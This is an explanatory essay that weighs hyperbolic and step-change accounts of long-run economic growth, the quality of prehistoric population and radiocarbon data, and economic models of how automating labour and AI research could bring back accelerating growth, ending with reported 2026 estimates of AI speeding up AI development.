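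If Roodman's model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. Roodman made a similar objection to Hanson's model, whose errors also seem to come in long runs. He accepts that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and that his own model cannot fully explain a change as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

### What 2047 would require

We can check the median date, 2047, with the formula for the time left. That date is 21 years away in 2026, so with B at 0.55, the economy should be growing at 1 / (0.55 × 21), or about 8.7% a year. It is actually growing at about 3%. On the same curve, growth should already have been 6.5% in 2019, but it averaged about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Growth on this curve would pass 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, in about 2041.

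This calculation leaves out noise and depreciation, but they probably don't explain the gap. Roodman reports s and B for the version of the model that he fitted to a million years of data. With those values, the simple formula gives 2058, and the full model gives a median of 2060.

The gap exists because, in Roodman's model, the economy's next change in size depends on its current size, not on its recent growth rate. The model therefore treats decades of slower growth as bad luck and projects an immediate return to the growth rate that long-run history implies for an economy of that size. We have no obvious reason to expect that. If we start from the observed rate of 3% instead, the formula gives 61 years, or 2087. But if growth stays at 3%, the formula will still give 61 years in 2087. Between 2000 and 2019, Roodman's projected date moved later almost as fast as time passed, which is what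 we'd expect if growth had stopped accelerating.

### Why did the acceleration stop?

Growth in both population and output stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century. World output has risen roughly ninefold since 1960, which should have more than tripled its growth rate if B is 0.55. Instead, output is now growing slightly more slowly than it did on average from 1950 to 2000.

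Kremer offers an explanation that keeps his mechanism. His simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. As population grows, technology improves faster, until births can no longer keep up and income per person rises for good. Once this feedback loop has made people rich enough, the demographic transition begins and the loop ends. Birth rates fall, partly because time spent raising children costs more in lost wages and partly because education matters more.

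Earlier slowdowns had different causes from the one since the 1960s. Population growth stalled or reversed after the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, and again during the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty, but it recovered each time. The recent fall in growth came with rising incomes, so the earlier recoveries are little reason to expect acceleration to resume by itself.

The hyperbolic model has failed as a law that population or output must follow. But Kremer's mechanism could still be correct if the only change is that extra output no longer leads to extra people. If something else could turn output into more inventors, as some economists think AI might, growth could accelerate again.

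One weakness of the broken-loop explanation is that Kremer developed it after the acceleration had stopped, so he knew what he had to explain. The United States also seems to be a counterexample. According to Roodman, its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person has grown steadily at about 1.7% a year since 1820. If population drives technology, we might expect such a large fall in population growth to have slowed income growth. But Americans also use ideas from abroad, so the number of inventors worldwide may matter more than the number at home. Kremer makes the same point about Belgium, which is rich despite its small population because it can use technology invented elsewhere.

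Standard growth theory gives some support to the broken-loop reading. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, growth settles at a steady rate because he assumed that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman shows that without this assumption, growth can accelerate. Suppose one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output, and over a generation people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Because output is four times as large, investment is too, so in the next generation each input gains four units instead of one and rises from two to six. Output reaches 36, having grown fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

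When output feeds back into every input like this, steady growth is very hard to get, and the economy usually either decays or explodes, depending on where it starts. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He reads the infinities in these models as a sign that the economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047.

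### One process with several phases

Unified growth theory, which the economists Oded Galor and David Weil set out in 2000, combines parts of both accounts. It describes stagnation, the industrial revolution and the fall in birth rates with one set of equations. For most of history, population is small, technology improves slowly, and any gain in output supports more people. As population grows, technology improves faster. Eventually technology changes so quickly that education becomes worthwhile, because educated people cope better with new methods. Parents start to have fewer children and spend more on teaching each one. The better-educated children speed up technology further, and since population growth no longer absorbs all the extra output, incomes rise.

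The underlying process never changes, but its results change sharply when education becomes worthwhile. So a sudden break in the historical record, such as the one Yakovenko finds around 1700, is not enough to show that a separate growth mode began. A long period of acceleration also doesn't show that growth must keep accelerating, because in this theory the acceleration leads to the fall in birth rates. Roodman acknowledges that models of this kind explain both the industrial revolution and the steadier growth of recent decades better than his own.

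## How good is the evidence about growth before 1800?

In both accounts, growth was extremely slow before farming and fast after 1800, but they differ on the thousands of years in between. If growth accelerated continuously, population should have grown faster and faster through the farming era, apart from setbacks such as plagues. If farming was a separate growth mode, population should have grown at roughly the same rate until shortly before industry. A good population record for those years could show which account is right.

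In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed Kremer's population figures and newer archaeological series that, as far as he knew, economists had not yet analysed. He found "approximately nothing" to suggest that industrial growth continued an older acceleration. A single change in the growth rate, spread over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, fitted the evidence at least as well. But he also concluded that we know very little about growth before modern times.

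### Where the population figures come from

Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer explains that their estimates from 200 BCE onward add up regional figures based mainly on written sources, such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, they had only archaeology and anthropology. Garfinkel concluded that the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer's table has seven estimates for that period, during which population rises 25-fold, so most of his evidence about how growth changed as farming spread comes from that paragraph.

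Later figures are uncertain too. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates of the Roman empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, although they all start from surviving census figures. Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty.

Compilers of population estimates also disagree about the early millennia. In Kremer's table, population became 3.5 times as large between 10,000 and 3000 BCE. Yakovenko fitted a line to a more recent collection of estimates, and it implies that population grew at a constant rate over that period and became about 12 times as large.

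Kremer knew his data were poor, but argued that random errors would hide his result rather than create it. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with fast growth, the opposite of what his theory predicts. He also considered whether McEvedy and Jones had built a theory into their numbers, and thought that if they had, the theory was that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off. Book and Sword suspects that people who compile atlases like theirs assume exponential growth and choose figures to match. Either assumption would make a continuous acceleration harder to find.

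Kremer got similar results from three other data compilations, which is a fair answer to the charge that bad data produced his finding. But the data still aren't good enough to support the finding, and the other compilers had to fill the same gaps in the record.

Garfinkel also looked at population estimates based on DNA. Geneticists can infer an "effective population size", but this depends heavily on genetic diversity and can change differently from the number of people alive. One commenter on his essay pointed out that if a tribe with better technology wiped out and replaced another, the total population could rise while the effective size fell. Garfinkel agreed that these estimates were probably useless for measuring actual population growth.

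### How much an error in the year 1 matters

The population estimate for the year 1 is especially important because it ends one long period and begins the next. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Suppose the first and last figures are right, but the middle one is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Yearly growth, 1 to 1500 | Change in growth rate |
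|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 times as fast |
| 255 million (1.5 times higher) | 0.042% | 0.034% | about a fifth slower |
| 113 million (1.5 times lower) | 0.033% | 0.088% | 2.6 times as fast |

Growth sped up between these two periods if Kremer's population figure is right, but it slowed down if the true population was 1.5 times as large. The two growth rates are equal if the true population was 231 million, which is 36% above Kremer's figure. The HYDE database's margin of error for that year is 75%, about twice that difference, so we can't tell from the data whether growth sped up.

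The end date matters as well. Kremer compares population growth before the year 1 with growth from 1 to 1600, which was 0.073% a year in his figures. With that end date, population growth still speeds up slightly, from 0.042% to 0.047% a year, even if there were 255 million people in the year 1. However, Garfinkel thinks the centuries after 1500 were unusual because maize and potatoes arrived from the Americas and allowed farmers in Europe and Asia to feed many more people.

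The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote the longest reply to Garfinkel, suggested comparing points as far apart as possible. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 would have multiplied it by 13,000, which is far too much. Kremer's figures give 3.6-fold growth between 1 and 1700. At that rate, the population in 10,000 BCE would have been only about 90,000, which is below even HYDE's wide margin. But if there were 255 million people in the year 1, the same calculation gives 1.5 million in 10,000 BCE, which is within the margin. Christiano provisionally accepted that the figure for the year 1 could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and that this would remove the evidence for acceleration between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

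### Does growth depend on population at all?

Garfinkel also fitted the hyperbolic equation, in which the exponent B measures how strongly growth depends on size. He started with the data from 10,000 BCE and added later dates one at a time. B was not clearly above zero until he included data up to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Growth might therefore have been unrelated or moderately related to population, but this range is inconsistent with Kremer's claim that growth was proportional to population.

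When Garfinkel gave more weight to longer intervals, B was above zero for most of the period, largely because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's weighted regressions show a clear link between population and growth in every sample ending after 4000 BCE. But his data go back a million years and include the change from foraging to farming, which may be enough to produce the link.

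A single change in the growth rate can make B positive even when population has no effect. Garfinkel's example is a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. The population is larger in the years when it grows faster, so the fitted B is above zero, even though something that happened in 1700 caused the growth. Kremer's estimate of about 1 for the whole of history therefore doesn't rule out a single step change. Testing for continuous acceleration requires leaving out the Industrial Revolution and checking whether growth was already speeding up before it.

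Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, but that growth accelerates without limit for any B above zero, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero is the more important question. He had started by testing whether B is 1 and never fully revised the document.

Roodman also complained that Garfinkel hadn't said what result would support the hypothesis. Garfinkel answered that, with accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5.

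The population record before 1700 is badly suited to testing this weaker claim, because it can't distinguish a B of zero from a B of about 0.5. If B is 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about eightfold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, as population grew 42-fold. That would be easy to detect with good data, but most figures for those years are guesses. Records are better from 1 to 1500, but population grew only 2.5-fold, so the growth rate should have risen only 1.7-fold. In Kremer's table, the rate over those centuries varies between −0.03% and 0.19% a year, which would easily hide such a change. Random errors also pull the estimate of B downwards, as Kremer noted, so Garfinkel's interval may be too low.

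### Christiano's case for continuous acceleration

Because the early data are such weak evidence, much of the disagreement is about which explanation to prefer before looking at them. Christiano interpreted Garfinkel's alternative as three exponentials, one for each era. He objected that this model has more adjustable numbers than Roodman's, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He also thought it fitted the data after 1500 very badly, because growth sped up over several centuries in that period, which has the most reliable figures.

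Christiano also objected that people take three exponentials seriously only because of a general sense that farming and industry were revolutions. This impression rests on the same kind of guesswork as the population figures Garfinkel rejects. Christiano argued that if we ignore both, continuous but irregular acceleration is the simpler assumption.

The historians' accounts use more than estimates of world output, but Garfinkel conceded that their evidence is "also far from great" and that they contradict one another. He did not accept that a step change has to look like a sum of exponentials. If an economy takes a few hundred years to change from one kind of growth to another, and the change spreads unevenly between countries, there is no reason to expect a neat curve during the transition. Hanson's own model had needed more than three plain exponentials.

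Garfinkel didn't think earlier growth was neatly exponential either. He thought growth in each era was most likely irregular but limited by a rough ceiling. For example, farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Fossil fuels removed that limit. Farming economies also had little organised research, few modern financial institutions and a mostly uneducated population. He found it plausible that some of these differences explain why industrial economies can grow faster.

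Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why. He also mentioned accounts that connect the changes. In Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made the machines worth running.

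They also disagreed about Britain. If a larger population produces more inventions, China should have had a large advantage, since it had about 30 times as many people. Yet Britain produced a very large share of the important inventions, and economic historians mostly think China was not close to an industrial revolution. Christiano replied that random variation in Roodman's model can shift events by about 500 years, so the model is compatible with either Europe or China coming first. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that the history of individual countries can hardly ever be evidence against the model.

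China also shows why population can be a poor measure of technical progress. Its population roughly doubled between 1000 and 1200 in McEvedy and Jones's figures, and more than doubled again in the eighteenth century. Garfinkel attributes much of the later rise to larger markets and to American crops, which grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat. According to one set of estimates he cites, China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano thought the Chinese population series was the only one good enough to count as evidence by itself. He thought continuous acceleration would fit it well after allowing for ordinary fluctuations.

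From history alone, Christiano concluded only that growth might or might not speed up again soon, and he thought this would hold even if Garfinkel were right about everything. Garfinkel saw somewhat less reason than before to expect a growth explosion. But he added that if growth has already jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should probably be above 50%. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

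### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate population without relying on the old guesses. Laboratories can date charcoal, bones and seeds by measuring how much of their radioactive carbon has decayed. If more people leave more of these remains, the number of dated samples from each century should rise and fall with population.

Garfinkel relied on published graphs of such counts because he found reconstructing the curves himself too laborious. Most of them showed a large, short burst of growth, which the researchers often attributed to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, population then stayed level or fell. In millennia that included a burst, population grew about as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from the year 1 to 1500. This is weak evidence against steady acceleration, because some regions were apparently already growing that fast thousands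 of years earlier.

Christiano distrusted this evidence because a random process with no special turning points also produces bursts of growth, and because researchers may be dating the start of "intensive" farming by looking for when population took off. Garfinkel thought these objections might be right, and gave about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon series were almost useless for choosing between the two accounts.

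Crema (2022), in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*, reviews the problems with the method. Sampling is very uneven. In one European database, a single site has 184 dates, while more than half of the 4,213 sites have only one. Archaeologists may also take extra samples from the earliest farming sites to find out exactly when farming arrived. The extra dates would look like a population boom, and few would suspect an error because researchers already expect a boom at that point. For more recent periods, archaeologists often have better and cheaper ways to date a site, so the number of radiocarbon dates falls towards the present. The method is therefore least useful for the last centuries before industry, where evidence of an earlier acceleration would matter most.

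Older remains are also more likely to have decayed or washed away, which makes early populations look too small and growth too fast. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* reports that correcting for this lowers the estimated long-run growth rate.

Despite these problems, radiocarbon counts give an average growth rate close to Kremer's. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) found that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years. Kremer's figures give 0.037% for 10,000 BCE to the year 1. It also found that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. If this is right, farming did not by itself start a faster growth mode, and something else must explain why growth in this period was so much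 faster than in the ice age.

*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reached a different conclusion by comparing radiocarbon counts with cemeteries, where a larger share of young skeletons suggests a higher birth rate. Both sources showed faster growth after farming arrived in Europe, and they were significantly correlated. This is some reassurance that radiocarbon counts measure population.

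Both findings could be true if farming caused a surge that later reversed, since average growth over thousands of years could still be low. Europe had large population reversals between 7000 and 3000 BCE. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes evidence of them in the number and size of settlements as well as in radiocarbon dates.

In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024), Lima, Gayo and colleagues claim to find Kremer's feedback in prehistory. They analysed radiocarbon counts from eight regions on six continents and found repeated waves of growth, lasting 365 years on average, among both foragers and farmers. Within nearly every wave, growth sped up as population rose and then slowed down. They interpret the acceleration as a feedback between population and technology, and the slowdown as competition for resources.

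However, their method makes this pattern likely even without feedback. They smoothed each series with a 200-year average and then picked out periods of uninterrupted growth. In a smooth series, such a period starts and ends with growth near zero, so growth has to rise and then fall in between. Even if the feedback was real, it stopped within a few centuries each time, which means there were several short accelerations rather than one lasting ten thousand years.

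### When did English productivity start to grow?

England has much better records than the world as a whole. Economists can also study its productivity directly, which matters because total output can hide progress. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed it, because most of the economy was farming.

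Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. Their starting point is that when land is fixed, more workers means lower wages, unless productivity rises. In its simplest form, the model is:

w = φ + a − α · l

Here w, l and a are the logarithms of the real wage, the number of workers and productivity, φ is a constant, and α measures how much extra workers push down wages. Given wages, population and α, we can solve the equation for productivity. The Black Death gives one way to estimate α, because it killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages.

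Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose sharply. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown between those dates, the same number of workers would have earned more. After 1630, population and wages began to rise together. From their full model, Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

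Several versions of the paper give the same starting date but different growth rates after it. The first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, while a 2023 draft put it at 3% until 1760 and 6% afterwards. The size of the second acceleration also depends on how the model treats land. Steam power made land less important because coal replaced fuel and fodder that had to be grown. If the model ignores this, the estimated jump in productivity around 1810 is much larger.

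A first acceleration around 1600 is too early to fit a sudden break caused by steam engines, but it fits Garfinkel's idea of a transition lasting several centuries. It is also compatible with continuous acceleration, because the estimate of zero growth before 1600 isn't precise enough to exclude the very slow growth that Kremer's theory implies. His world population figures for 1200 to 1500, combined with his estimate that landowners received a third of output, imply productivity growth of less than 0.2% a decade. Over the 340 years before 1590, that adds up to about 6%, which would be very hard to see in medieval wages. Bouscasse and colleagues confirm that Kremer's rate is within their range of uncertainty.

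They also found that population responded to income much more slowly than in Kremer's simple model. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague, population took more than a century to recover half the loss. Wages could therefore stay well above subsistence for centuries. Over such periods population is a poor guide to output, even if it works over thousands of years.

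Even for England, the estimates conflict. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. An earlier series by Gregory Clark implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. In another reconstruction, by Stephen Broadberry and others, income per person grows slowly but steadily from 1270.

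## Why might advanced AI speed growth up again?

The case for expecting AI to speed up growth depends on whether machines could do the work that people do now, not on these uncertain figures for ancient populations and medieval wages. If they could, an economy could turn extra output into extra workers, as farming societies did when better harvests kept more children alive. The old feedback between workers, ideas and output could then start again.

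### Labour that output can buy

Economists call an input to production accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people can spend part of what they produce on new machines. Labour was also accumulable under Malthusian conditions, but this ended when richer families began to have fewer children. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argued that AI could make labour accumulable again.

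In Kremer's model, everyone can use the same idea at once, so if output is used to add workers as well as machines, and technology improves too, each expansion makes a larger one possible. But if the number of workers stays fixed, extra machines add less and less to output. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops until nobody is left to use them. An AI that could do the workers' jobs would remove that limit.

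AI might not have to replace workers perfectly to speed growth up. In many of the growth models Davidson reviewed, it is enough for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to rise above one. In another model, automating a fixed set of tasks boosts growth only temporarily, so machines have to keep taking over new ones. Davidson concluded that explosive growth would require AI that quickly automated a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use.

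### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

A simpler version of this argument is more than twenty years older. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a growth model in which machines could either help workers or replace them. The full paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derives this growth rate of output, g:

g = (a + h·n + c·p) / (1 − k − c)

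Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. A 1% increase in human labour raises output by h%, a 1% increase in computers raises it by c%, and a 1% increase in all other capital raises it by k%.

Hanson set technology growth at 1% a year, population growth at 1.5% and k at 0.5. He assumed computer prices would halve every two years, a fall of about 35% a year with continuous compounding. When machines replace people, the weight on human labour moves to computers.

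| | h (human labour) | c (computers) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most jobs | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Some jobs stay human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

The growth rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 45% makes the economy 57% larger after a year. In the middle row, customers still want people to provide some services, perhaps for the status of having a human servant.

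Growth rises tenfold because the equation's numerator becomes five times as large and its denominator halves. The numerator rises because a quarter of the weight moves from population, which grows by 1.5% a year, to computers, whose price falls by 35% a year. The denominator falls because the economy can now use its output to buy nearly all the inputs it needs.

Hanson's model predicts a faster steady growth rate, not growth that keeps accelerating. This result relies heavily on computer prices continuing to halve every two years. The model also assumes that new machines are available immediately and never wear out. Hanson still considered the estimate conservative, because in the model a larger economy doesn't make technology improve faster.

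In a variant where people learn from production experience, the effect is far more abrupt. Reducing h from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. It's hard to believe that automating such a small share of work would have so large an effect. This variant is weak evidence because the chosen numbers put the economy very close to runaway growth before any automation.

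The model also explains why past automation didn't have these effects. When machines do only some jobs, they make the remaining human jobs more valuable, and wages rise with output. Once machines can do nearly every job, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, although people who own capital may become much richer. Past wage growth is therefore little evidence about what full automation would do. The change could also be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

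### Davidson's estimate

Davidson estimated a probability of more than 10% that world output would grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He based this on a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. Both numbers are personal judgements. Progress in AI since 2021 is a reason to raise the first, but it is much weaker evidence about the second.

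Most economists had not expected such a speed-up. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, the survey showed them growth rates from the twentieth century and didn't mention AI or the longer history of acceleration. On average, they also rated their own expertise in the subject at only 6 out of 10.

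Whether advanced AI would speed growth up again depends partly on why growth stopped accelerating. Davidson thinks the demographic transition was responsible, because several models imply that growth would otherwise have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, even though new ideas were becoming harder to find. If the cause was instead the growing difficulty of research, acceleration might not resume even if AI let investment expand the supply of labour. Without advanced AI, Davidson expects growth to slow, because a population that grows more slowly will supply fewer new researchers.

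### Copying workers, building machines and automating research

AI could raise growth by adding workers, by building machines faster or by speeding up research. These could happen years apart.

Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run another copy on any suitable computer. The number of AI workers depends on how much computing power is available and how efficiently the software uses it. If engineers halve the computing power each worker needs, the same computers can run twice as many. But a single jump in the number of workers raises output only once, so growth stays high only if companies keep adding computers or improving the software.

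Many goods also require physical work. If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, the supply of physical labor could also be increased through investment. According to Trammell and Korinek, automating production would speed up growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. The growth rate would then depend on how fast the machines could build more of themselves. For output to grow by 30% a year, their number would have to double about every 32 months.

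Automated research could begin with far less construction, because AI systems can improve software on existing computers. But faster AI research would not itself be explosive growth, because it would not raise world output directly. A laboratory could make its AI a hundred times more efficient while the world economy hardly changed until other businesses used that AI. Faster research could, however, make the other two kinds of growth possible sooner.

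### When does automated research accelerate?

Researchers usually study this with an equation for producing ideas that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the form that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses, it is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology improves.

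If β is above zero, technological growth slows toward zero when the number of researchers is fixed. Human researchers can then keep growth steady only if their numbers keep rising.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the amount of computing power. The number of AI researchers is then C multiplied by A, so better software creates more researchers. Putting this into the equation gives:

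growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, the result depends only on which of λ and β is larger. Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies their progress by 2^λ. It also makes further improvements 2^β times harder. In the examples below, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and λ is 0.5.

| | β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
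|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| Accelerating growth | 0.25 | 12 months | 6 months | 2.5 months | 5.2 years |
| Fading growth | 0.75 | 12 months | 2 years | 4.8 years | 25 years |

In the accelerating case, efficiency (A) would reach infinity after 6.3 years. In the fading case, efficiency improves forever, but each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before. So fully automating research does not guarantee accelerating growth.

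We can estimate which case applies by looking at past research. Growth stays constant when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. For example, if research effort grew by 20% a year and technology grew by a steady 40%, λ would be twice as large as β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures research effort by the number of human researchers and finds that AI software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which points to accelerating growth. In that case, the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could create much better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

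This estimate comes from a period when research teams grew gradually, but automation could multiply the number of researchers thousands of times. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that crowding would probably get worse. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume they can do this however many researchers there are. Epoch AI still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but the past record supports this less strongly than it first appears to.

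### Feedback through the wider economy

The analysis so far has held computing power fixed and included only one kind of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an economy with several research sectors that help one another through a technological feedback loop. Better software, for example, might speed up research on chips, and better chips would then speed up research on software. The paper also includes an economic feedback loop, in which better technology raises output and people spend some of that output on more research.

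Their condition for explosive growth is that the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. We can see how the loops add up by extending the equation for a single sector. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the economy's output by m%, and that computing power grows in proportion to output. The growth rate of A is then proportional to:

A^(λ + λm − β)

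Growth accelerates if λ + λm is greater than β. The first λ comes from running more researchers on the same computers, and λm comes from buying more computers. In the table's fading case, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, so growth would start to accelerate if m were above 0.5. Doubling the efficiency of software would then have to raise the output of the whole economy by more than 41%, which is a demanding requirement. It would be much easier to meet in an economy where AI already did most of the work.

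According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output, whether the AI makes products, provides services or does research.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, made growth reach a mathematical infinity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation spread to new tasks fast enough. The result shows that a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal, but the six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

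### The time each improvement takes

All these equations assume that AI improves continuously, with each improvement immediately speeding up the next. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help them build another. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

If every round of improvement takes at least a month, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, and because each makes a finite improvement, the total is finite too. Growth can still accelerate enormously. For example, suppose each round adds the square of the current level. If rounds have a fixed length, growth gets faster and faster but the level is finite at every date, whereas the continuous version of the equation reaches infinity in finite time.

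Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds of improvement get shorter quickly enough. Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and therefore think twice as fast themselves. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. More generally, Ord proves that reaching infinity in finite time requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one.

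Generation times are unlikely to fall to zero. Ord estimates that designing better training methods takes months, and that replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. AI systems can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but repeated changes to those tools alone would probably soon stop helping.

Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate for a while, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off near some limit. Suppose each generation doubles an AI's efficiency, and the generation time falls from a year to a minimum of three months. Growth would rise from one doubling a year to four, which is a sixteenfold improvement every year. This pattern looks more like one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes than Roodman's continuous curve, although the theory behind it is closer to Kremer's.

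Growth could be disruptive without approaching infinity. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the old pace would take one year. However, progress in most of these models means an increase in A, the efficiency of software, which could improve greatly without AI becoming better at every kind of thinking.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI companies already use their own models in much of their research, so we can look for early signs of this feedback. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude models lead 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1% in February.

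According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based this figure on about 15,000 tasks taken from internal records. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. It rated more than 90% of the work as at least "collaboration" between people and AI, but none as fully autonomous. This is not strong evidence, because Anthropic used its own model to rate its use of that model.

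The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If AI caused 60% of the extra progress, for example, its contribution would make research 1.6 times as fast.

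Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

AI's clearest gains are in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. By this measure, the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

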